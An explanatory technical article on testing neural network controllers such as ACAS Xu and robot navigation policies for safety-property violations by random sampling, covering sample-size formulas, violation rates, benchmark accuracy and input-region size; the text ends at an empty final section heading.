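# Testing neural network controllers for unsafe behaviour by random sampling: how accuracy depends on the number of samples and the size of the input region

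## What the test checks and how it is run

A neural network controller is a neural network that chooses what a machine does next. Its input is an observation, a list of numbers such as sensor readings, and its output is an action, such as a speed or a turn. In reinforcement learning, where the network learns by trial and error, the controller is usually called a policy. Engineers have tried such controllers in robots, cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes its decision rules by hand. An engineer can learn very little from reading thousands of weights about what the controller will do with an observation that did not occur in training. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor behaviour in unfamiliar settings among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot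 policies.

Random sampling is the simplest way to look for unsafe behaviour in a controller. The tester states a rule that the controller must obey, draws random inputs from the situations where the rule applies, runs the network on each input and counts how often the output breaks the rule. The tester must be able to run the network but does not need to know how it works.

### Two test cases

Much of the research uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with a prototype replacement made up of 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its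 relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. The network scores five possible outputs, "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks, which give 186 pairs of network and property. Some pairs originally took days to check, and the checks on a few never finished. The yearly competition for verification tools now allows under two minutes for each pair, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

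The other recurring case is mapless navigation, in which a small robot has to reach a target among obstacles with no map, only a few short-range distance readings. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, trained such controllers in simulated arenas four metres square, some with fixed obstacles and some with moving ones, and then ran them on a real Turtlebot3. The network's 13 inputs are 11 laser distances and the distance and heading of the target. Each output is the score of one action, a combination of speed and turn. The controller takes the action with the highest score, whereas in ACAS Xu it takes the one with the lowest, so a tester who moves from one case to the other can easily get the sign wrong.

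### Writing the rule as a property

A safety property consists of an input region and a condition on the output. Take the rule "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". Marchesini and colleagues number the laser readings from 0 to 10, scale them to run from 0 to 1, and write the rule like this:

- the front reading, number 5, lies between 0 and 0.05;
- the other ten readings lie anywhere between 0 and 1;
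- the distance and heading of the target lie anywhere between −1 and 1;
- for every such input, the chosen action must not be action 4, which is "forward".

The first three lines give an interval for each of the 13 inputs, and together these intervals form a box. The 0.05 is the smallest scaled distance, found by measurement, at which a robot moving at full speed can still turn away from an obstacle ahead. The remaining intervals are as wide as possible, so the property covers every target position and every arrangement of obstacles to the sides.

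A violation, or counterexample, is an input in the region for which the controller breaks the condition. The violation rate, p, is the share of the region's volume made up of violations. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output must never be negative. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so the condition does not hold across the region. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the network breaks the condition at 8,951 of 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%. A test that reports only whether a violation exists would give the same result if just one of those points had failed.

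### What a violation proves, and what a clean run does not

Falsification means searching for a violation, while formal verification means trying to prove that none exists by reasoning about all the inputs in the region at once. Verification tools usually print "sat" when a violation exists and "unsat" when they have proved there is none, though many newcomers assume the reverse.

Random sampling is a form of falsification. The property is a claim about every input in the region, so one confirmed violation refutes it. A clean run, in which no violations are found, does not prove the property, because violations may lie between the sampled points. Earlier certification work on the ACAS family had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues considered even that insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour. A clean run is still statistical evidence,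 and its strength depends on the number of samples.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, spreads sample points evenly over the region, refines the most extreme outputs, and prints "unsat" (no violation exists) if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its own description, in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, calls that verdict high-confidence but unsound, meaning it can be wrong. The competition also includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark in which every property is false, so any "unsat" verdict is a mistake. Some of its violations sit where standard search methods have trouble finding them.

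Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Each ReLU is either on or off, so n of them can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the NP-completeness result to networks with a single input and layers only four units wide. Testers sample because running a network on one input takes far less computation. NNV, another competition tool, combines sampling with proof. It first tries a fixed number of sampled inputs and begins the slower proof only if none of them is a violation.

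### The procedure

1. Write the property as a single number, the margin, which is positive when the controller obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. For a forbidden action, take the best score among the other actions and subtract the score of the forbidden one. (Where the lowest score wins, as in ACAS Xu, take the forbidden action's score and subtract the lowest of the others.) Decide in advance how to count a tie.
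2. Choose the number of samples, n, and draw n inputs from the region. For a box and uniform sampling, draw each input independently and evenly from its own interval. Save the random seed.
3. Pass all n inputs through the network together, as a batch.
4. Count the inputs with a negative margin. That count divided by n is the estimate of the violation rate.
5. Run each of these inputs again, one at a time, in the software that the machine itself will use. Check that the input really lies in the region and that the output really breaks the condition.

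Because step 3 processes the samples in a batch, using more of them adds little time. Marchesini and colleagues needed about 0.053 seconds for 100 samples and 0.060 seconds for 10,000, while the formal verifier ProVe took more than two and a half minutes on the same properties.

They use a slightly different version of step 1. They subtract the forbidden action's score from every output, including its own, and count a violation when the largest difference is zero or less. If the outputs are 3, 1 and 2 and the first action is forbidden, the differences are 0, −2 and −1. The largest is 0, so the input is a violation. A tie for the highest score also counts as a violation. The algorithm is the version to reuse, not the inequality printed beside it, which requires the forbidden action to score below every other action. With outputs 2, 1 and 3, that inequality fails even though the robot would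 pick the third action and break no rule.

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let d be the distance to the obstacle in front and g the distance to the target, both scaled from 0 to 1. The network has two ReLUs, and each one supplies the score of an action:

- forward = max(0, 5d + g − 1)
- turn = max(0, 1 − 5d)

The robot takes the action with the higher score. The rule is that it must not go forward when d is at most 0.2, so the region is d from 0 to 0.2 and g from 0 to 1. The margin is the turn score minus the forward score. Suppose five random draws are as follows.

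| d | g | Forward | Turn | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The third draw violates the property. The controller's outputs are 5 × 0.18 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.6 for forward and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for turn, so the robot drives toward an obstacle that is too close. The estimated violation rate is one in five, or 20%.

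This network is simple enough that the exact rate can also be calculated. The network chooses forward over turn wherever 10d + g is greater than 2. These points form a triangle of area 0.05 within a region of area 0.2, so p is 25%. Even at that rate, about one run in four would draw five safe points and find no unsafe behaviour.

### One decision or a whole rollout

The properties so far concern a single decision, in which the controller receives one observation and picks one action, so testing them needs no simulator. But the main concern is often what happens over time. A robot that picks "forward" once near a wall may avoid hitting it by turning at the next step. Even if the robot obeys the rule at every step, it may still end up in the path of a moving obstacle.

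To test for a collision, the tester has to run the controller together with its environment for many time steps, which is called a rollout. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem using disturbances, which are things in the environment that the controller does not choose, such as the movements of pedestrians or other vehicles. One sample is then a starting state plus a disturbance for every time step. If these are fixed and nothing else is random, the rollout is always the same, so the tester can replay a violation exactly.

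A margin can also be defined for a whole rollout. One of the survey's examples is the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At each time step, the test computes the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and keeps the larger. The margin is the smallest of these values over the rollout, and it is negative exactly when the aircraft broke the rule. The five steps of the procedure stay the same, but each sample now requires a full simulation, and the space of possible samples grows with every time step.

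This test suits only requirements that a finite rollout can violate. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. No finite rollout can refute a liveness property such as "the robot eventually reaches its target", because the robot might still reach it later. If the requirement sets a deadline, a single rollout that misses it is enough to refute the requirement.

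### False alarms

A violation found in simulation shows that the controller is unsafe only if it could also happen on the real system. The result of a rollout depends on the simulator as well as the controller. If the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones, the test will find collisions that the real robot would avoid, and if they are stronger, it will miss collisions that can happen. Corso and colleagues point out that cars and aircraft operate in environments that are difficult to model, so a violation found in simulation needs to be checked on a better simulator or on the machine itself.

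Rounding can make two programs disagree about whether a point very close to the boundary breaks the rule. In the two-input network above, the point d = 0.12, g = 0.8 gives both actions a score of exactly 0.4, so a tiny rounding difference can decide which action wins. The verification competition used to accept violations that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it with a point that broke only the loosened version. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to meet the original input limits exactly, and the organisers re-run it in one fixed software environment. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its score, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

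The property itself may also be wrong. The second ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The violations were genuine, but the rule was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even for a distant aircraft, and this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. Checking the eighth property revealed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already given signs of that discrepancy, and the planned remedy was to retrain the network. The calculation doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so someone who knows the system has to look at the violating inputs.

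### Two meanings of accuracy

The accuracy of such a test can mean its detection probability, which is the chance that n samples include at least one violation if violations exist, or its estimation error, which is the gap between the violation rate in the samples and the true rate. In the hand-worked example, the test detected the problem but underestimated the violation rate by five percentage points.

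A test can estimate the violation rate accurately and still miss every violation. Suppose that one input in a million is a violation and the tester draws 1,000 samples. About 999 runs in 1,000 will find no violations and give an estimate of zero, which is off by only 0.0001 of a percentage point. Such a test may be good enough for choosing the safer of two robots, but it is close to useless for checking a rule that allows no exceptions.

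## Deciding how many samples to draw

The number of samples a test needs depends on the violation rate p and the acceptable chance of missing every violation. The tester could calculate this number if p were known, but in practice it isn't, so the tester has to decide which values of p the test must detect.

### The detection formula

One random input is a violation with probability p and safe with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws n inputs independently, the probability that all of them are safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The detection probability is whatever remains:

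detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the two-input network above, where p is 25%, five draws give a detection probability of 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, and 11 draws give 96%.

To turn the formula round, let δ be the accepted chance of a miss, for example 5%. The test needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

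n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and the requirement becomes roughly ln(1/δ)/p. This shortcut is always slightly on the safe side (it gives 300 samples where the exact formula gives 299). For a 5% chance of a miss, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so a tester can remember the rule as "three divided by p".

| Violation rate p | n for 50% detection | n for 95% | n for 99% | n for 99.9% |
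|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of fifty, takes only 2.3 times as many samples, but detecting violations that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples at every level of certainty.

For small p, the detection probability depends almost entirely on np, the average number of violations per run. The probability is about 10% when np is 0.1, 63% when np is 1, 86% when np is 2 and 95% when np is 3. For example, if one sample in a thousand is a violation on average, more than a third of runs of a thousand samples will contain none.

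Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, report a miss of this kind. Their small network had three inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and one output that had to be positive. A million random samples produced no violation, but a formal method that adds up the volume of all the unsafe parts of the region then found a violation rate of 0.00012%. They rightly present the result as a warning that sampling can fail even with a considerable number of samples. The miss is consistent with the formula, since np was 1.2 and a run of that size therefore had about a 30% chance of finding nothing. About 2.5 million samples would have reduced that chance to 5%.

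### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that p stays the same from one draw to the next. It does not include the number of inputs, the size of the network or the shape of the unsafe area, so two networks with the same p need the same number of samples, even if one has five inputs and the other five hundred. However, p itself can change a great deal with the choice of input region.

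Testers can easily draw dependent samples by accident. A tester who runs 1,000 samples twice with the same random seed has tested 1,000 inputs, not 2,000. Observations within a rollout are also dependent, because a robot that is near a wall at one time step is usually still near it at the next. Ten rollouts of 100 steps each may contain little more information than ten independent draws. When the property concerns a whole rollout, n is therefore the number of rollouts, not the number of time steps.

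The value of p is fixed only while the network, the property and the sampling distribution stay the same. If an engineer retrains the controller halfway through the test, the earlier samples support no certain conclusions about the new network, and the count has to restart from zero.

The tester can stop early only after a confirmed violation, which shows that the controller is unsafe. If each draw has probability p of finding a violation, the first one takes 1/p draws on average. With a p of 1%, an unsafe controller will usually fail within the first few hundred draws, even if the plan allows for 30,000. A controller without violations always requires the full number of planned draws.

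### Why about 1/p samples are unavoidable

Birbil and Chi (2026) prove in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* that a cleverer analysis of random samples cannot reduce the number needed to find rare violations. The paper is about decision software in which a trained model makes a forecast and an optimisation program acts on it, for instance by dividing electricity production among power stations under an emissions cap. But the theorem holds for any input distribution and any rule that sorts inputs into safe and unsafe, so it also applies to neural network controllers.

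Two controllers can behave identically except in one small pocket of the input region, where one breaks the rule and the other obeys it. If the pocket fills a share p of the region, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that happens, the two tests produce the same data, and no statistical method can tell the controllers apart.

Birbil and Chi turn this into a limit as follows:

1. For p up to one half, (1 − p)ⁿ is at least e^(−2np).
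2. If n is below ln(1/(2δ))/(2p), that quantity is greater than 2δ, so the unsafe controller gives a clean run more than 2δ of the time.
3. A method that answers "safe" after a clean run is then wrong about the unsafe controller with probability above 2δ.
4. A method that answers "unsafe" after a clean run is always wrong about the safe controller.

No method can therefore keep its chance of error at δ or below for both controllers. Choosing the verdict at random when no sample is unsafe doesn't help, because a method that passes the safe controller often enough will also pass the unsafe one too often.

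With δ at 5% and p at 0.1%, the theorem shows that at least about 1,150 samples are needed, whereas the table above gives 2,995. Most of the gap comes from approximations in the proof. A falsification test reports only violations that the tester has confirmed, so it never flags a safe controller as unsafe. If none of the n samples shows a violation, the test must report "none found". Its chance of a miss is therefore exactly (1 − p)ⁿ, and 2,995 is the smallest n that keeps this chance at or below 5%.

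The limit applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution when the tester has no further information about where violations lie. Birbil and Chi point out that it still applies when the tester samples only small disturbances around one input, because those disturbances also have a distribution, which the theorem covers. A tester can avoid the limit only by using something else, such as the network's weights or a search that steers later samples towards inputs with small margins. Birbil and Chi avoid it because the forecast, the optimisation program and the violation rule in their systems are all linear and the disturbances are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve). This lets them calculate the violation rate around a given input with a single optimisation and one evaluation of the normal distribution. There is no such formula for a controller with hundreds of ReLUs.

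### Violation rates in real networks

How demanding the 1/p requirement is depends on the rates that occur in practice. The best-documented case is the second ACAS Xu property, the "clear of conflict" rule that turned out to be too strict, usually written φ2. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran a million random samples on each of 32 networks that violate φ2, as a check on ε-ProVe, their method for mapping the safe parts of a region. The violation rates ran from about 0.15% to 2.8%, and half of them were above roughly 1.6%. (The printed rate for network 3.7 is 0.18%, but the other figures in its row imply about 1.2%. The range is the same either way.)

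Formal calculations agree with these estimates. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli computed the exact rate for three of the networks.

| Network | Rate from a million samples | Exact rate | Time for the exact calculation | Samples for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | about 2,000 |
| 4.3 | 1.44% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | about 210 |
| 5.8 | 2.26% | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min | about 135 |

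The violations in this group are easy to find. A 95% chance of detecting one requires between 106 uniform samples, for the network with the highest violation rate, and about 2,000, for network 4.9. The million samples took about half a second for each network.

The robot controllers tested in the same work need even fewer samples. The property was that the robot must not move forward when obstacles are close. The exact violation rates were between 21% and 28% for three mapless navigation networks with nine inputs and one with 13. At these rates, 10 to 13 samples are enough to find a violation in each controller with 95% probability.

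Unsafe networks don't necessarily have rates above 0.1%. Marzari and colleagues tested only some of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and they picked the unsafe ones from instances that competition tools had already solved. The earlier example, in which a million samples missed the unsafe behaviour, involved a much smaller network with a rate more than a thousand times lower than that of network 4.9.

Violation rates also depend on the inputs and the exact wording of the safety property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives guaranteed limits on the probability of a violation for nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. Its version of the property counts an input as unsafe when "clear of conflict" gets the best score rather than the worst, so its figures are not comparable with those above. They do prove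 that networks trained for the same job can differ, because the probability of a violation is at most 1.5% for network 1.6 and at least 2.8% for network 3.1.

### Detection over a collection of networks

Researchers usually judge a test on a collection of unsafe networks and report the share it catches. Each network has its own p, so the expected share is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over the collection. This average can behave very differently from the formula for one network.

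Suppose that the violation rates p in a collection of networks are spread log-uniformly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹. A fifth of the networks then have a p between 1% and 10%, another fifth between 0.1% and 1%, and so on for each of the five tenfold ranges. This assumed spread represents a tester who does not know even the order of magnitude of p. The table compares it with a single network in the middle of the range, at a p of 0.0316%, and with the 32 ACAS Xu networks, using their published rates.

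| Samples | One network, p = 0.0316% | Log-uniform collection | 32 ACAS Xu networks, φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 25% | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 45% | about 99% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 98% | nearly 100% |

For the single network, almost all of the rise in detection happens between 100 and 10,000 samples. A tester needs 58 times as many samples to go from 5% to 95% detection, for any small p. For the log-uniform collection, the same rise takes about 70,000 times as many, from 7 samples to nearly 490,000.

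This is because a given n splits the collection into networks that the test almost always catches and networks that it almost always misses. With 10,000 samples, a network whose p is above 0.1% is practically certain to fail the test, while one whose p is below 0.001% has at most a 10% chance of failing. The outcome is uncertain only for networks whose p is near 1/n. Drawing ten times as many samples lowers this dividing line tenfold, and since each tenfold range of p holds a fifth of the networks, detection rises by about 20 percentage points. The curve for the collection is the average of the individual networks' curves, which are steep but start to rise at different values of n.

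The average can also be calculated directly. Let p_max and p_min be the ends of the range. As long as n is well above 1/p_max and well below 1/p_min, the detection rate is close to

(ln(n × p_max) + 0.577) / ln(p_max / p_min),

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the integral over p. For 1,000 samples, the formula gives (4.605 + 0.577)/11.513, or 45%. The number of samples appears only inside a logarithm, so equal steps in accuracy require equal multiples of n.

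The ACAS Xu networks show almost none of this flattening. Their highest violation rate is only about 19 times the lowest, so their violations all go from usually missed to usually caught at similar sample sizes. A steeper curve in a published experiment therefore suggests that the violation rates are more similar.

Putting the average violation rate of a mixed collection into the formula for a single network gives too few samples. In the log-uniform collection, the average p is 0.87% because the few networks with high rates dominate it. The formula then gives 344 samples for 95% detection, but 344 samples would detect violations in only about 36% of the networks.

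A second run catches a smaller share of the remaining networks than the first run caught of the whole collection, because the networks that the first run missed mostly have very low rates of unsafe behaviour and the second run will probably miss them too. If a run of 10,000 samples catches 65% of the networks, two such runs are equivalent to one run of 20,000, which catches 71%. Treating the runs as independent for the collection as a whole would give 88%, because it assumes that the second run catches 65% of the remaining 35%.

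The detection rate on a collection thus depends as much on the collection as on the test. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) includes a random-testing baseline named randgen, which found violations in 28 of the 47 ACAS Xu pairs of network and property that the best tools showed to be unsafe. Those 47 pairs include the 32 networks with known φ2 rates. With 10,000 uniform samples per pair, random testing would almost certainly have caught all 32, and with 300 it would have caught about 29 on average. This suggests that randgen drew few random inputs, probably no more than a few hundred per pair, so its 40% miss rate does not show what sampling could achieve with more.

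### How safe networks inflate overall accuracy

Many benchmarks contain safe networks as well as unsafe ones, and some reports count a test as correct when it finds a violation in an unsafe network or finds none in a safe network. Sampling is always right about the safe networks, however few samples it uses, since there is nothing for it to find. If s is the share of safe networks and D is the detection rate on the unsafe ones, then

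overall accuracy = s + (1 − s) × D.

Adding safe networks to the log-uniform collection changes the results as follows.

| Samples | Unsafe networks caught | Accuracy if half are safe | Accuracy if 90% are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 72.5% | 94.5% |
| 10,000 | 64.9% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| 100,000 | 84.2% | 92.1% | 98.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

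In the last column, a test that misses three-quarters of the unsafe networks is still 92.5% accurate. A program that draws no samples and always prints "no violation" would be 90% accurate. The column also makes extra samples look nearly useless, since drawing ten thousand times as many raises accuracy by only about seven points.

The ACAS Xu benchmark of 2021 has a milder form of the same problem. The best tools proved 138 of its 186 pairs safe and found violations in 47. Always answering "safe" would be right for 75% of those 185 pairs. The random baseline found 28 of the 47 violations, a detection rate of 60%, but its overall accuracy would be (138 + 28)/185, or 90%.

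The competition avoids the problem through its scoring. According to Bak and colleagues, in 2021 a correct proof of safety earned 10 points, a violation that random tests or simple attacks could also find earned 1, and a wrong answer lost 100. The baseline never answered "safe" and finished with 28 points. If it had done so after every clean run, it would have gained 1,380 points for the safe pairs and lost 1,900 for the 19 violations it missed, ending with −492. The penalty has since risen to 150 points, according to Ladner and colleagues.

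If a report gives only the overall accuracy and the share of safe networks, s, readers can still calculate the detection rate, D. Rearranging the formula gives D = (accuracy − s)/(1 − s). For example, if 90% of the networks in a benchmark are safe and the accuracy is 95%, the test caught half of the unsafe ones.

The labels need to come from a source other than the test. If a researcher labels a network safe because random sampling found no violations, sampling will always reproduce that label and the measured accuracy will be meaningless. Marzari and colleagues used a formal verifier, VeriNet, to confirm that two networks with no sampled violations were safe.

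### Choosing n when p is unknown

The number of samples needed depends on the violation rate p, which the tester does not know. Before drawing any samples, the tester therefore chooses the smallest violation rate that matters and computes n for that rate. Detection becomes more likely as p grows, so a test planned for a rate of 0.1% is at least as likely to detect violations in any controller with a higher rate. It may be much less likely to detect them in controllers with lower rates, a limitation the tester accepts in advance.

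Suppose the tester wants at most a 1% chance of missing a robot controller that breaks the "do not go forward" rule on at least 0.05% of the region. The number of samples needed, n, is ln(0.01)/ln(0.9995), which rounds up to 9,209. At the speeds that Marchesini and colleagues measured, the robot's network can process that many inputs in well under a tenth of a second.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool built around a threshold of this kind. The user supplies a property and a threshold θ, and PROVERO decides whether the property is true for less than a share θ of the inputs. It requires only the ability to draw independent samples.

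Whether any positive threshold is acceptable depends on the rule. Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that training is itself a random process, so a network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every possible input, and that it may be reasonable to accept one that fails only on very unlikely inputs. This is sensible for a robot vacuum cleaner that sometimes bumps into chairs. If a single failure could kill people and the rule allows no exceptions, the threshold is zero. The formula then gives an infinite n, so the tester needs a proof instead. Even with a positive threshold, a violation rate measured by uniform sampling doesn't show how often the machine will meet the violating inputs in use.

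When samples take little compute, the calculation can also start from the number of samples that time allows. The smallest rate of unsafe behaviour that n samples can detect with 95% probability is about 3/n. For an ACAS Xu network, a million samples take half a second and can detect any rate of at least 0.0003% with that probability, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000 samples when testing single decisions of a small network.

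If one simulated rollout takes ten seconds, the 2,995 runs needed for a threshold of 0.1% take more than eight hours on one machine, and the 29,956 runs needed for 0.01% take about three and a half days. Failures of mature systems can be extremely rare, as Corso and colleagues note, and plain random search may then become impractical. The threshold has to be a compromise between the failure rate that matters and the rate that the tester can practically test for. If the two differ, a report of the test should state both.

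A tester with several controllers or properties has more chances to miss something. Allowing each of k tests a δ/k chance of a miss keeps the total chance at or below δ, because the probability that at least one test misses is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The number of samples per test grows only logarithmically with k. With a threshold of 0.1% and a total risk of 5%, testing all 45 ACAS Xu networks takes 6,799 samples per network, compared with 2,995 for one network tested alone.

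A run planned in this way contains about three violations on average if violations occur at the threshold rate and the accepted chance of finding none is 5%. Three confirmed violations are more than enough to refute the property, but Birbil and Chi warn that a handful cannot show which inputs cause the failures or how widely the failures are spread.

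## Choosing the input region and what its size costs

The violation rate p, which sets the number of samples, depends in turn on the input region. With uniform sampling,

p = (volume of the violations) / (volume of the region).

The unsafe fraction is the size of the unsafe part of the region divided by the size of the whole region. Changing the region always changes the denominator and often changes the numerator too. A region can be large because it has wide intervals or many inputs or, when each sample is a rollout, because it covers many time steps.

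### Wider intervals and more inputs

The volume of a box is the product of its widths. Suppose a tester widens the region but the set of violations stays the same. Doubling the width of one interval then halves p, and doubling all d widths divides p by 2ᵈ. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/p, so it grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ. This factor is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 8,192 for the 13 inputs of the navigation robot. If every interval becomes only 10% wider, the tester needs 1.6 times as many samples with five inputs and 3.5 times as many with 13.

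Adding inputs can have the same effect. Suppose every input in the region runs from 0 to 1 and the violations form a cube of side 0.1.

| Inputs | Violation rate p | Samples for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 13 | 10⁻¹³ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The reported speed for the ACAS Xu networks is half a second per million samples. At that speed, the test takes 0.15 seconds with five inputs, about four hours with ten and nearly six months with 13.

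The cube is a strong assumption, because it means that the controller fails only when every input lies in one particular tenth of its interval. With ten inputs, a cube that fills 1% of the region spans 63% of each input's interval, so a violation rate of only 1% can come from a failure region that covers most of the range of every input.

Published safety properties differ widely in volume. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives a "do not go forward" rule for a robot whose inputs are five laser readings and two numbers for the target position. The front reading lies between 0 and 0.05, its two neighbours between 0.03 and 0.08, and the outer two between 0.95 and 1, so the robot has an obstacle right ahead and open space on both sides. The target can be anywhere. If a tester let the four side readings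 run from 0 to 1, the region would be 160,000 times as large, because each of those four intervals would be 20 times as wide. Suppose the controller drives forward in 1% of the narrow region and nowhere else. About 300 samples from the narrow region give a 95% chance of finding a violation, while the wide region needs about 48 million for the same chance.

The same work introduces CROP, which generates properties automatically during training. After an unsafe event such as a collision, CROP draws a small box around the observation that preceded it. It merges similar boxes by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each input, which can add a lot of volume. For example, two equal seven-input boxes, shifted by half a width along every input, merge into a box with about 17 times the volume of either. Even if every point in both original boxes is a violation, those points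 fill only about 12% of the merged box.

### When a larger region makes violations easier to find

The calculations so far assume that widening the region adds no violations. In general, the new violation rate is an average of the rates in the old region and in the part the tester has added, weighted by volume:

new p = (old volume × old p + added volume × added p) / (old volume + added volume).

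Widening the region lowers p, the probability that a random sample is a violation, only if violations are rarer in the added part than in the original region. If they are more common in the added part, widening the region makes them easier to find.

The table shows this for the two-input robot from the first section, whose inputs are the obstacle distance d and the target distance g. It compares the original input region, where d is at most 0.2, with two others.

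| Range of d | Area of region | Area of violations | p | Samples for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | none to find |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 25% | 11 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 4 |

The tester can never find the fault in the narrowest region, because the network turns correctly when the obstacle is very close and starts to go wrong only beyond 0.1. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it always drives forward, so p rises sharply as the region widens to include those distances. Whether the extra violations matter depends on whether the rule should apply that far out, since a robot may have good reason to drive forward when the obstacle is 0.4 away.

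Some added inputs do not change p. If the robot also receives a battery reading that doesn't affect the network's output, the triangle of violations becomes a prism with the same cross-section, and p is still 25%. If a failure requires each of k inputs to lie in a particular tenth of its interval, and the other inputs have no influence, p is 10⁻ᵏ however many other inputs there are, so a controller with 100 inputs can be as easy to test as one with three.

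*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), a study of how to spread software tests over a program's inputs, calls the share of failing inputs the failure rate and their arrangement the failure pattern. It sorts failure patterns into scattered points, strips and blocks. A strip that runs across the whole region keeps the same share of it when the tester extends the region along the strip, but an isolated block's share shrinks whichever direction the region grows.

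The set of inputs that cause violations can also grow in proportion to the region, so p stays the same. Suppose a robot turns the wrong way whenever its target is on the left. The target is on the left for half of all headings, so p is 50% whether targets are up to one metre away or up to ten.

Very wide regions can thus have very high violation rates. In the navigation study by Marchesini and colleagues, 12 of the 13 inputs covered their full range, and partly trained controllers broke the three rules on 74% to 81% of the region on average. At a rate of 74%, three samples are enough for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

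For a fixed number of samples n, enlarging the input region always makes a particular pocket of violations harder to find. If the region becomes c times as large, only n/c samples on average fall in the original region. A tester may then find many violations in the new part and none in the old one. Those violations are enough to refute the property, but the tester may still miss faults that need repair.

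The tester should choose the input region to match the rule being tested, because shrinking the region to save samples means the result no longer covers the inputs left out. If an especially important situation fills a tiny share of the region, the tester can define it as a separate property and draw samples for it alone. Testing the whole region is still necessary to find faults that nobody expected.

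### Longer rollouts

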